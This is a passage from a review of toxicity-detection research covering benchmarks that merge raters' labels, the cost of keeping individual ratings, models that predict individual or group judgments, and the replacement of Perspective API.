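Such a survey could be small. If researchers drew 100 recent toxicity papers at random and found five that tested a detector on anything other than a single label per text, the true share would probably lie between about 2% and 11%. They would need to read each paper's evaluation closely, because an F1 score looks the same in a results table whether the labels came from a majority vote or from one reader. At least two people should classify every paper and publish their separate answers, since they may disagree about what counts as testing for subjectivity.

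## Why standard benchmarks keep one label per text

Most toxicity researchers test detectors on datasets that someone else built, so they can compare different raters' judgments only if the creators kept the ratings separate. A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring method that many teams share. Balayn and Bozzon describe the dataset as a set of texts, the labels people gave them, and those people's features. For the lava comment, that means the comment, its ten ratings, and details such as each rater's age and gender. A standard benchmark keeps only the comment and the label "toxic".

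### What a benchmark would need

Balayn and Bozzon give seven specifications for assembling these three parts, from choosing a definition of bias to reporting the choices made. The definition of bias comes first because it determines what the creators need to know about raters. Under group fairness, a detector should work equally well for people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender, so the creators need to record that attribute. Under individual fairness, it should treat similar people alike, so the creators have to decide what makes two readers similar. Balayn and Bozzon warn that the list of relevant traits could be long.

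They drew their list of traits from psychology research, in which judgments of toxicity depend on the reader, the wording and the context, such as who is writing to whom. Age, gender and education came up repeatedly. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that these traits aren't enough. A benchmark that recorded age and gender but didn't link each person's ratings together would miss most of the stable differences between readers.

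The right mix of raters depends on the metric. A sample that mirrors a site's users gives a fair average, but if a group makes up a tenth of the users, only about 100 of 1,000 raters will belong to it. Recruiting equal numbers from each group makes comparisons between groups more precise, but the overall average then needs reweighting.

Recruitment is also difficult. Crowd workers have to represent the site's users, but few will stay long enough to label a whole dataset, so those who leave need replacements with the same traits. Balayn and Bozzon recommend asking workers about more traits at the start, because the dataset's creators may be unable to find the same workers later. They also expect to repeat the process as a site's users and comments change.

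### What existing test sets keep

For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues had CrowdFlower workers label about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. At least three workers labelled each tweet, and the majority's choice became its label. The team dropped tweets without a majority, which left 24,802.

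In the dataset from Davidson and colleagues, a majority of raters labeled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but raters were unanimous about only 1.3%. Roughly three in four of the tweets labeled hate speech had at least one dissenting rater. The classifier's overall F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. After reading the errors, Davidson and colleagues concluded that raters had probably skimmed some tweets, including one that objected to a slur in a team's name. The classifier's predictions on those tweets still counted as errors.

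DICES-350, the set of chatbot conversations, is at the other extreme. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations. The table compares these two datasets with five others.

| Dataset | Raters per text | Ratings available | Information about raters | Usual target for a detector |
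|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia toxicity | about 10 | individual | age, gender, education, first language | majority label |
| Wikipedia personal attacks | 10 or more | individual | education and first language, among others | majority label (ROC-AUC); share of raters (rank correlation) |
| Davidson's tweets | 3 or more | vote counts | none in the paper | majority label (precision, recall, F1) |
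| Civil Comments | 4 to 10 | individual | which ratings came from the same person | merged label |
| Measuring Hate Speech | usually 4 | individual | race, among others | score adjusted for raters' strictness |
| D3CODE | about 32 | individual | country, age, gender, moral values | depends on the study |
| DICES-350 | 123 | individual | age, gender, race, education | depends on the study |

DICES-350 comes closest to meeting the rater specifications, but its 350 chatbot conversations are a poor match for the comments on a news site. Wikipedia's comments are a better match, but they have too few ratings from some groups. Even so, six of the seven datasets include individual ratings, so developers could test detectors on them without collecting new data.

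These well-known datasets are better documented than most. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 78 gave no demographic information about raters. Age and gender were each recorded in 33. Sexual orientation and political leaning were among the least recorded traits, recorded in only six and three datasets respectively, although Kumar and Madhyastha found sizeable differences in how these groups rate toxicity. The texts are often unsuitable too, because 73 of the datasets used keyword searches, which over-represent obvious abuse compared with the mixture a moderator sees.

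Developers of guard models also score against single labels. OpenAI and the Qwen Team both report F1 scores on ToxicChat, and calculating F1 requires one correct answer for each message. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, cite other tests that use merged labels, including Jigsaw's 2019 toxicity competition and safety tests of the language model Llama 2.

### Documented causes

The best-documented cause is that dataset creators merge ratings before publishing them. According to Pandita and colleagues, creators commonly collect three to five ratings per text and publish one combined answer. Creators also often leave out the identifiers that show which ratings came from the same person. Teams that download such a dataset can't recover the missing information.

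*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces the custom of collecting three to five ratings per item to a 2008 paper by Rion Snow and colleagues, and points out that the number comes from research on machine learning, not on its evaluation. A model can learn from many noisy labels because their errors partly cancel out, but this doesn't show how many ratings a test needs.

Benchmark creators have also designed their questions to reduce disagreement. Wulczyn and colleagues used 1,000 comments to test several wordings of their question about personal attacks, and kept the one on which raters agreed most. To decide how many raters to use, they measured how well groups of different sizes predicted the majority label of ten other raters. The ROC-AUC was 0.885 for one rater, 0.955 for three, 0.971 for five and 0.985 for ten. More raters would have added little, so ten was a sensible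 number for finding the majority's answer, but the experiment didn't test whether ten was enough to describe the views of any particular group.

Money is another cause. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google researchers Korn and Welty (2026) say that most researchers use one to five raters per text. They name limited budgets as one reason so few have studied what happens when a test ignores disagreement. Wang and colleagues also found that only 20 of their 135 datasets had benchmarking as a stated goal. Many creators may have merged their ratings because they wanted to train a detector or study online abuse, and had no plans for a shared test.

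### Plausible causes

Researchers may want a single score per system because leaderboards, the public tables that rank systems, require one. A benchmark can produce that score while keeping several labels per text. For example, it can average a detector's accuracy over ten raters. SemEval ranked its entries by cross-entropy against the distribution of raters' labels.

Detectors that answer only "toxic" or "not toxic" don't require benchmarks to keep one label per text either. For each comment, Gordon and colleagues compared one such answer with ten labels. The output format probably encourages developers to think in terms of right and wrong answers, but they can still count how many readers would agree with the detector.

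Privacy explains missing demographics better than it explains merged ratings. Balayn and Bozzon warn that tests of this kind use raters' personal information, and a combination of age, race, education and sexual orientation might identify someone. But a random number can link a person's ratings without revealing any of those traits. In Wang and colleagues' review, 21 papers discussed anonymisation, more than any other ethical issue. The methods they describe protect the people who wrote the posts, so this doesn't show that concern for raters led anyone to merge ratings.

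Researchers may also get too little recognition for dataset work. Balayn and colleagues say the field faces a structural challenge in acknowledging well-built datasets as valuable scientific contributions. If researchers earn more credit for a new detector than for a better test, they have little reason to spend a year recruiting raters. This is an informed judgment about incentives, not a measurement of how much they affect the choice of labels.

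### What separate ratings would cost

A benchmark of 5,000 texts with three ratings each needs 15,000 ratings. Collecting ten ratings from each of eight groups would raise that to 80 per text, or 400,000 in total. Kennedy and colleagues paid $7 for 26 comments, or about 27 cents each. At that rate, the smaller benchmark would cost about $4,000 and the larger one about $108,000. Their raters answered several questions about most comments, so asking only one should cost less, but recruiting people from small groups would cost more.

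The larger figure assumes that each rater counts towards only one group. If the eight groups are two genders, three age bands and three levels of education, each rater belongs to three of them. Thirty well-chosen raters per text could then provide at least ten ratings from every group, and the benchmark would need 150,000 ratings. It would need many more to compare combinations of traits.

Measuring opinion about one particular text is much more expensive. If *p* is the share of readers who find it toxic, the number of ratings needed for a given margin of error at 95% confidence is

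ratings needed = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

For an evenly split text and a margin of ten percentage points, the number of ratings needed is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. Collecting that many from each of eight groups for each of 5,000 texts would take 3.84 million ratings. The ten ratings of the lava comment are far too few by this standard. Six of the ten raters found it toxic, so the share of similar readers who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

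But a developer can learn whether a detector works worse for a group without knowing how its members split on every text. Suppose one member of each group rates each of 1,000 texts. If the detector matches 80% of a group's ratings and all the ratings are independent, the margin of error for that group is about 2.5 percentage points. Eight groups would need 8,000 ratings, about half as many as the conventional benchmark.

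Ratings by the same person aren't fully independent, however, because someone who is strict about one comment tends to be strict about others. If each person rates *m* texts, the effective number of ratings is roughly

effective ratings = ratings / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in the detector's agreement with ratings that comes from differences between raters. If 50 people in a group rate 20 texts each and ρ is 0.1, their 1,000 ratings give about as much precision as 345 independent ones. The margin of error rises to about 4.2 points for one group and is about 6 points for the difference between two groups. A sample of this size could detect a ten-point gap but not a three-point one.

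In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues looked for the smallest number of human ratings that would reliably identify the better of two simulated systems. One system's answers followed the raters' split on each text, and the other was the same except for added noise. With 30% noise and ratings modelled on Kumar's data, comparing the systems by accuracy against the majority took 2,500 ratings, and one rating per text worked best. Comparing them by the distance between their splits and the human split took 1,000 ratings, and 120 per text worked best.

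The simulation supports the conclusion that testing for the full range of opinion can be cheap, but 1,000 ratings at 120 per text cover only eight texts, too few to represent a site where people argue about both football and religion. The simulated noise also affects all texts in much the same way, whereas a real detector may fail on one dialect or subject.

The 2026 paper resampled real ratings to preserve raters' habits. In Kumar's data, the same people rated each batch of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues kept those batches together, they needed 2,500 ratings to distinguish the two systems by accuracy, compared with 500 when they ignored who had rated what. A plan that treats ratings by the same person as independent can therefore call for far too few ratings. Neither paper tests how many ratings it takes to identify a detector that performs worse for a particular group, which the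 2026 paper leaves for later work.

### Whether comparing progress requires one label

A simple, shared score lets researchers see whether detectors are improving. If each team recruited its own raters, a higher score could mean either that a detector had improved or that the new raters happened to agree with it more. This is a good argument for using the same texts, labels and formula, especially when comparing new results with older ones.

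Dorner and Hardt proved that, with a large enough fixed budget, the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is usually to collect one label per text for as many texts as possible. Suppose an individual rater matches the majority of all potential raters 80% of the time. A majority vote of three raters would match it about 90% of the time, which makes the measured gap between two classifiers 1.32 times as large. For the same money, the developer could label three times as many texts once each, which helps more because it reduces random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

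*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings. Rankings were more stable when raters judged a set of documents once than when they judged half as many documents twice.

These results are a reason not to collect three ratings per text and merge them. For ranking detectors by how well they match the majority, the extra ratings would be better used on other texts. Three ratings are also too few to learn how opinions vary. Korn and Welty similarly conclude that one to five raters per text often give neither enough breadth nor enough depth.

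Dorner and Hardt also assume that everyone accepts the majority view of the whole rater population as correct. Their theorem can fail when label errors systematically favour the worse classifier. They consider this unusual, but contested comments can cause it. In the earlier example, System C was more accurate than System D on majority labels but less accurate for the average reader. If one randomly chosen reader labelled each comment, D would probably score higher, and a larger test would make that more certain.

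Which of the two is better depends on whether the site wants to satisfy the majority on each comment or agree with as many individual readers as possible. When a benchmark has only one label per text, its users can't make that choice themselves. With a fixed set of individual ratings, all teams could calculate both scores on the same data and still compare the majority score with older results.

A system can also score higher on majority labels while doing worse for people who disagree with the majority, as with Systems A and B. The score can rise without the model improving, for instance when an operator switches Qwen3Guard between its strict and loose modes.

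### What has changed since 2023

Suitable data has become less scarce. DICES-350 (2023) and D3CODE (2024) have far more ratings per text than Wikipedia's ten and keep each rating separate. SemEval's shared tasks have also shown that a competition can rank systems without a majority label.

A limited budget is now a weaker reason to keep one label per text, at least for tests that compare systems on the whole range of opinion. Korn and Welty have released the simulator behind *Forest vs Tree* for free, so a team can estimate how many texts and raters it needs before paying anyone. The output format is also less of an obstacle, because a developer can ask a language model for a probability, or for the answer a particular kind of reader would give, without training a new classifier. The model's answer may still be wrong.

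Practice has changed less than the available tools. In March 2026, Korn and Welty still described one to five raters per text as the norm. Two months later, Pandita and colleagues wrote that the main constraint on their work was the scarcity of datasets with many ratings per text and a persistent identifier for each rater. Collecting that many ratings is expensive, but giving each rater a random identifier adds almost nothing to the cost.

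## Whether models can predict how different readers judge

If each rater has a persistent identifier, a developer can find out which readers a detector serves badly. The developer can correct this in the detector only if a reader's past ratings help predict the next one. In the earlier example of 100 comments, the majority label matches the average reader on 92. If the same four readers dissent every time, a model that learned who they were could match every reader on all 100. If chance decides who dissents on each comment, no model can be expected to match the average reader on more than 92, and tests on individual ratings would show a gap that developers couldn't close.

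Real readers fall between these two cases. Models that learn from a person's earlier ratings predict that person's judgments of new comments clearly better than a model that predicts the same judgment for everyone. They are much less accurate for people without earlier ratings to learn from, even when given those people's age, race and gender.

### A separate output for each rater

A conventional detector has one output, the probability that the majority would call a text toxic. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave their model one output per rater:

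1. A shared language model, BERT, turns the post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Each rater has a small layer that turns those numbers into a prediction of that rater's label.
3. In training, the error for a post counts only the raters who labelled it. The shared part therefore learns from everybody, while each rater's layer learns from one person.
4. If the site needs a single decision, it takes the majority of the predicted labels.

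They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech. Against the majority label, their model's F1 was 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a conventional detector. Precision rose from 0.50 to 0.59, but recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60, so the conventional detector might be better for a site where missing abuse is the main concern. The extra layers added only two minutes to a 20-minute training run. Training 18 separate models took more than two and a half hours and gave a lower F1, 0.535, because each model learned from only one person's labels.

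The model with 18 outputs had an F1 of 0.632 when scored against the raters' own labels. Davani and colleagues don't report that score for the conventional detector, so their experiment doesn't show how much the model improved predictions of individual raters' labels.

The Gab raters labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. In a second dataset, on emotions, some of the 82 raters labelled fewer than 100 texts, and the same design outperformed the conventional one on only two of six emotions. Excluding the 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 labels raised that to four. The design also cannot make predictions for people who have never rated anything, and they are most of a site's users.

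### Learning a profile from about 20 ratings

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) predicts individual raters' judgments with a method borrowed from film services, which predict what a customer will think of a film from a short list of past ratings. It uses the large American dataset by Kumar and colleagues, in which most people rated about 20 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The model combines three lists of numbers, which represent the comment, the groups the rater belongs to and the individual rater. The individual's list starts out random and becomes a learned profile as training adjusts it until the predictions fit that person's ratings. The model can also learn from people who rate alike, so it needs fewer ratings from each.

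Two later studies used the same data. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) gave the model a written description of each rater, including demographic details and answers to a survey about online content. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) added the rater's earlier ratings to a similar description. They used an OpenAI text model to convert the description and the comment into numbers, then trained a small network to predict the rating from them.

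The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, in points on the scale. A model with no information about the rater predicts the same rating for everyone, as a detector trained on majority labels does.

| Study | Information about the rater | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | none | 0.90 |
| | groups | 0.81 |
| | groups and learned profile | 0.61 |
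| Fleisig and colleagues | none | 0.88 |
| | demographics | 0.79 |
| | demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Jaggi and colleagues | none | 0.75 |
| | demographics | 0.71 |
| | earlier ratings | 0.66 |
| | all three | 0.61 |

Information about the rater reduced the error in every study, by 19% to 32% for the best version. But the 32% comes from Gordon's study, which had the weakest baseline. Jaggi's model had an error of 0.75 using the text alone, which improves on Gordon's baseline by about half as much as Gordon's profiles did. Part of the profiles' early advantage may therefore have come from comparing them with a weak text model. Some of the remaining error must come from raters' own inconsistency, which no model can predict.

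Some of the gains may also come simply from accounting for how strict each reader is. Gordon and colleagues mention an earlier result in which shifting an ordinary detector's scores up or down by a fixed amount for each rater made it far more accurate for individuals. That shift captures only a rater's strictness, and a site could achieve the same effect with one shared score and a separate threshold for each person. The errors in the table don't show how much a profile adds beyond that.

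Demographics seem to help more here than in Orlikowski and colleagues' tests, where they hardly improved predictions for new raters. This is probably because the model in Fleisig's study could recognise individual raters from their survey and demographic answers. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one person, so a full set came close to identifying the rater. The test also set aside only about one comment in 20, so most of the test raters would have had other ratings in the training data. One answer by itself was nearly useless. The error was 0.88 when the model had only the rater's race and 0.87 when it had only their opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem.

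### How much data each person has to supply

Twenty ratings were enough for a useful improvement in Jaggi's study, where earlier ratings alone cut the error from 0.75 to 0.66, more than demographics did. The method also matters. Jaggi and colleagues tried learned profiles of the kind film services use, which reduced the error only from 0.81 to 0.80, although Gordon's version had worked well on the same data. Putting the person's details and past ratings into the prompt of an ordinary language model worked better, with an error of 0.69 for a model from Mistral AI.

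Other results suggest that models need more examples. Dutta and colleagues trained a language model on 50 to 400 examples from ten raters and found that it imitated them better with more examples. They concluded that a rater's perspective would be hard to learn from fewer than about 100 examples, though it isn't clear whether they mean 100 per person or 100 from all ten. Larger training sets also made the model worse at matching ten other raters, who were experts and had labelled a different set of comments.

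Survey answers are easier to collect than ratings, but leaving out demographic questions doesn't fully protect raters' privacy. Jaggi and colleagues could predict a rater's race 47% of the time and gender 63% of the time from answers about things like social-media use.

### Choosing whose predicted votes count

Once a model can predict each rater's judgment, an operator can decide whose judgments should determine the outcome. In jury learning, this works as follows:

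1. The operator fills 12 seats by description, for example six women and six men, with three of the 12 Black.
2. The program draws raters from the dataset who fit the seats, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions.
3. It repeats this with many other raters who fit the same seats.
4. It reports the median result and how often the juries differed.

The operator can change the jury without collecting new labels, or use different juries for different subjects. However, no juror reads the comment, so the verdict is only as good as the predictions. These were about equally accurate for the groups that Gordon and colleagues compared. Using profiles reduced the error most for the raters whose judgments the ordinary detector predicted worst. The average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

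Eighteen moderators from Discord and Reddit designed juries for an imaginary platform. On average, the share of non-white jurors in the 16 usable designs was 2.9 times that in the original data. The juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 14% of comments. Both the jurors and the model changed in that comparison, so it doesn't show how many of the differences came from the moderators' choice of jurors.

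### Predicting what the targeted group would say

Fleisig and colleagues tried to automate the choice of jury members for comments that attack a group. One language model identifies the group that a comment targets, and a second predicts how raters from that group would rate the comment. If their predicted average differs from the majority's, the site can treat the majority label as doubtful.

A model given information about the raters predicted the target group's average rating with an error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model without that information. Errors were larger for individual members of the group, at 0.73 and 0.89 respectively. Each comment had only five raters, so the "average" for a small group is often based on one or two people.

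The first step is a weak point. On 100 comments the researchers labelled by hand, the model named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least one right group 81% of the time. When it missed a group, the comment was most often about race. If the model names the wrong groups, the second step predicts the views of the wrong people, even if that step works well.

It is harder to tell which groups the predictions fail for. Fleisig and colleagues report the largest errors, above 1.24, for groups including liberals, political independents and transgender people, and errors below 0.66 for groups including conservatives and non-binary people. But by Gordon's count, liberals and independents made up roughly 70% of the raters in this dataset. Errors above 1.24 for both would push the overall average well above the roughly 0.7 the paper reports, so these group figures can't be right as printed.

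### Grouping raters who agree

When raters have supplied too few labels for a profile, a developer can pool people who seem to think alike. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, did this without any demographic information:

1. For each pair of raters, they calculated the agreement on texts that both had labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa.
2. A standard clustering program sorted the raters into groups, usually three, with high agreement inside each.
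3. A vote within each group gave the group's label for a text.
4. They trained a model with one output per group and took the majority of its outputs as the final answer.

Across 13 hate-speech datasets, most in African languages, the average F1 was 0.739, compared with 0.612 for a model trained on majority labels. Half of this gap comes from two datasets where the majority-label model seems to have failed. It scored 0.474 on the English posts from Gab, which is what a program would get by never flagging anything, and 0.210 in isiZulu, which is about what a program would get by giving every text the same label. Without these two datasets, the averages are 0.725 and 0.661.

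Clustering itself contributed little to that result. The method needs more raters than labels per text, and only six of the 13 datasets had that. On those six, the model with one output per cluster averaged 0.721 and the model with one output per rater averaged 0.715. In another version of the design, clusters did much better (0.736 compared with 0.603), but three quarters of that difference came from one language, Igbo.

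Belay and colleagues also scored every model against the majority label. Their results support keeping ratings separate during training, even for a developer who only wants to predict the majority label. But the results don't show whether the model can predict how each cluster of readers would judge a text, which is what readers in the minority would want to know.

### Asking a language model to judge as somebody else

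Persona prompting needs no ratings. A developer describes a person in the prompt, such as a 60-year-old Black woman with a degree, and asks a language model to judge a comment as that person would. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) tested this by comparing the answers of three small models from 2023 and 2024 with ratings from real people who fitted the descriptions. The ratings came from the Measuring Hate Speech data and the offensiveness part of POPQUORN.

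| Model | Hate speech: ROC-AUC without persona | Change with persona | Offensiveness: ROC-AUC without persona | Change with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.730 | −0.022 | 0.607 | −0.069 |
| Mistral | 0.622 | +0.018 | 0.547 | −0.081 |
| Qwen2 | 0.770 | −0.008 | 0.661 | −0.022 |

The persona made predictions worse in five of the six cases. Larger and newer models may well do better, but these results don't support assuming that a persona helps.

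Reliance on stereotypes could explain the models' poor predictions. However, with the personas, Mistral gave almost every comment in each dataset the same label, whoever the rater was, so the longer prompt may simply have disrupted its answers. Cai and Zafarani list stereotyping as a risk but don't measure it. A direct test would compare the gap a model predicts between two groups with the gap in their actual ratings.

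Predicting judgments from a persona always involves one kind of stereotyping, because two people with the same description receive the same prediction, apart from any randomness in the model's answers. Most disagreement is between people in the same group, and a model given only a persona can't predict which of them will object.

Training helps somewhat. When Cai and Zafarani trained two small language models on ratings, adding descriptions of the raters raised ROC-AUC by 0.005 and 0.006 on hate speech and by 0.024 and 0.075 on offensiveness in the POPQUORN dataset. They attribute the larger gains to POPQUORN's contested texts and small number of comments. But the POPQUORN test used raters from the training data, while the hate-speech test used new raters, so the models may again have learned to recognise individuals in POPQUORN.

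Cai and Zafarani also built a model that predicts from the text first and then adds a correction for the rater's demographics:

final score = text score + α × demographic correction

The weight α is close to 0 when the text-only prediction is confident and rises towards 1 when it isn't. This helped most on comments that divided raters. The correction could make predictions worse on comments that all raters had labelled the same way, because the prediction for a comment such as a death threat doesn't need adjusting for the reader's age.

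Language models predict a group's average judgment better than one member's opinion. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They checked the answers on 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the relevant group. For women's views, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. People asked to guess the percentage tended to guess too low, and the model's estimate was more accurate than one person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group.

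Three to five ratings is still a small sample. If a group is evenly split on whether a comment is toxic, the share of four random members who call it toxic is typically off by 25 percentage points. Amin and colleagues also found that letting a model reason at length could make its estimates worse, because it shifted from predicting people's reactions to applying a rule about what counts as toxic. They still recommend asking people when a group is small or combines several traits.

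### Using a model's uncertainty to find contested texts

A developer may only need to know that readers will disagree about a comment, not who will object, for instance when deciding whether to send it to a moderator. The model's own uncertainty is the natural signal of disagreement, but ordinary training makes it unreliable because majority labels don't record how the vote split.

A model with one output per rater can estimate disagreement from the spread of its predicted votes. In the Gab data, Davani and colleagues found that this spread tracked the raters' actual disagreement more closely than a conventional detector's confidence did. But a model they trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. Knowing how the vote split on each training text is therefore enough to train a model to predict disagreement.

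Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained language models to give a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1 that matches the share of human raters who chose that label. The models first learn from written explanations of why people might disagree about a text. In a second round, training rewards them when their confidence is close to the raters' actual share. If three of five raters call a post offensive, the ideal answer is "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6.

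On 3,057 posts with five ratings each, the results for Qwen3, a model with eight billion parameters, were:

| Training | F1 against the majority label | Correlation with the raters' split | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Majority labels | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Lu's method | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

So the model got better at predicting how readers split and no worse at predicting the majority judgment. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because for a post that divides readers evenly, an estimate of the split from five ratings is off by about 19 percentage points on average.

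Lu's correlation of 0.75 is not directly comparable with Davani's 0.47. Davani's concerns only how divided the raters were, while Lu's also rewards a model for predicting which way they leaned. A detector that was always fully confident and usually correct would therefore score well on Lu's measure without recognising a single contested post. The error in the predicted share is more informative here, because overconfidence on a divided post increases it.

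The skill also depends on the task. When Lu and colleagues trained the model on sarcasm and tested it on offensive posts, its correlation with the raters' split was 0.53, down from 0.58 before any training. Training on positive and negative emotions instead raised it to 0.60. A developer who wants a detector to recognise divisive comments therefore still needs several people to rate comments of the kind it will process.

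## What follows for choosing and deploying detectors

A newspaper or forum that wants a toxicity detector usually gets one from a supplier and has to judge it by its published scores. Since 2017, the standard choice has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw. A site sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

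### What a Perspective score means

A score of 0.7 might seem to mean that 70% of readers would find the comment toxic, or that the comment is fairly severe. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it means neither. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so at best 0.7 is the chance that a text is toxic in a collection like that one. Real comment sections contain far less toxicity. If *s* is the score and π is the share of a site's comments that are toxic, then

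chance that the comment is toxic = *s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π))

| Score | Half of comments toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

The table assumes that the scores were exactly right for the balanced dataset and that the site's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in the dataset. Real figures could be better or worse, but a site that removed every comment scoring above 0.7, on the assumption that such comments are probably toxic, could easily be removing mostly harmless ones.

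Jigsaw did publish guidance on thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers had validated those thresholds only for particular collections of text, and that many studies chose a cut-off without explaining or even reporting it. A publisher can do better with a sample of its own comments. Its moderators label some comments at each score level, and it removes comments automatically above the level where

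share that moderators would remove > cost of a wrong removal / (cost of a wrong removal + cost of a miss)

If the publisher considers a wrong removal three times as bad as a miss, the share has to exceed 75%. The result still depends on whose labels the publisher uses.

The score also departs from Jigsaw's published definition, under which a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues say raters could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. They also doubt that toxicity reliably drives people away, citing a 2025 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. An argument can repel some readers and hold the attention of others, so the experiment doesn't refute the definition, but one score can't describe both effects. Perspective also scores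 only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so abuse later in a long comment doesn't affect the result.

### Perspective as a measuring instrument

Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 18 critiqued Perspective and 83 tested it as a detector. The other 140 used it as a tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter language models' training text, and 61 to grade the models' output.

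Some of these papers measured things that Perspective wasn't built to detect. When another team compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold produced an F1 above 0.33. A score that measures toxicity well can still measure political incivility poorly, and a researcher who reports only the score won't notice.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. One team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The team's rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in the toxicity part of HELM, a widely used set of tests. A lab that compared its new model with last year's published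 scores could have reported progress that came entirely from Jigsaw's update.

Errors are even harder to find when developers use Perspective both to filter training text and to evaluate the resulting language model. Perspective gives high toxicity scores to harmless text in African American English and to slurs that gay people have reclaimed, so filtering removes some of this writing from the training data, and the evaluation can't reveal the loss. Nobody outside Jigsaw can trace the cause of these errors, because Jigsaw didn't document who the raters were.

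Other detectors may be no better than Perspective, which beat academic hate-speech models in tests on realistic data but still performed poorly. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own finding that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

### Replacing Perspective

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that demand for such standalone tools has fallen and that it won't directly help users move to another one. After that date, nobody can repeat a study that depended on live scores. Hartmann and colleagues have saved the scores of 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to check old results on those texts but not score new ones.

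Publishers have to replace Perspective, and each of the obvious candidates shares one of its problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It also covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service always provides its latest model under the same name, so the model can change without notice. Open guard models that take a written policy as input avoid both problems if the operator saves the model and the exact wording of the policy, but the operator has to write that policy.

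A threshold chosen for Perspective will be wrong for any of these detectors. A comparison of seven detectors shows that the size of the error depends on the texts.

### Seven detectors on the same sentences

For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. A hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 hostile phrases, sometimes followed by a call to act against the group. Since only the group's name changed, any difference between groups came from the detector. The table shows the average scores that six of the detectors gave to hateful sentences about two of the groups.

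| Detector | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest score of the six to abuse of "woke people" and the second highest to the same abuse of Christians. A publisher that switched from Perspective to OpenAI's service would give Christians more protection than before and "woke people" less. It couldn't correct both changes by moving the threshold, because they go in opposite directions.

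The scores can't be compared directly across detectors, because each has its own scale. From the services' decisions, Fasching and Lelkes estimate that Mistral's flags text above 0.629 and OpenAI's above 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both. The averages therefore don't show how many sentences each service would flag, but they do show whether a service rates attacks on some groups as more serious than attacks on others.

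Detectors are most uncertain about attacks on people for their class, education or interests. Hateful sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82 across the detectors and those about race 0.79, while those about class averaged 0.58 and those about education 0.56. Scores also varied more for class and education. Some of this difference may be correct, because many hate speech policies protect race but not education. But the general-purpose models received no policy in this test, so their scores reflect each model's defaults about which groups to protect, and a site that buys one of these models also gets its defaults.

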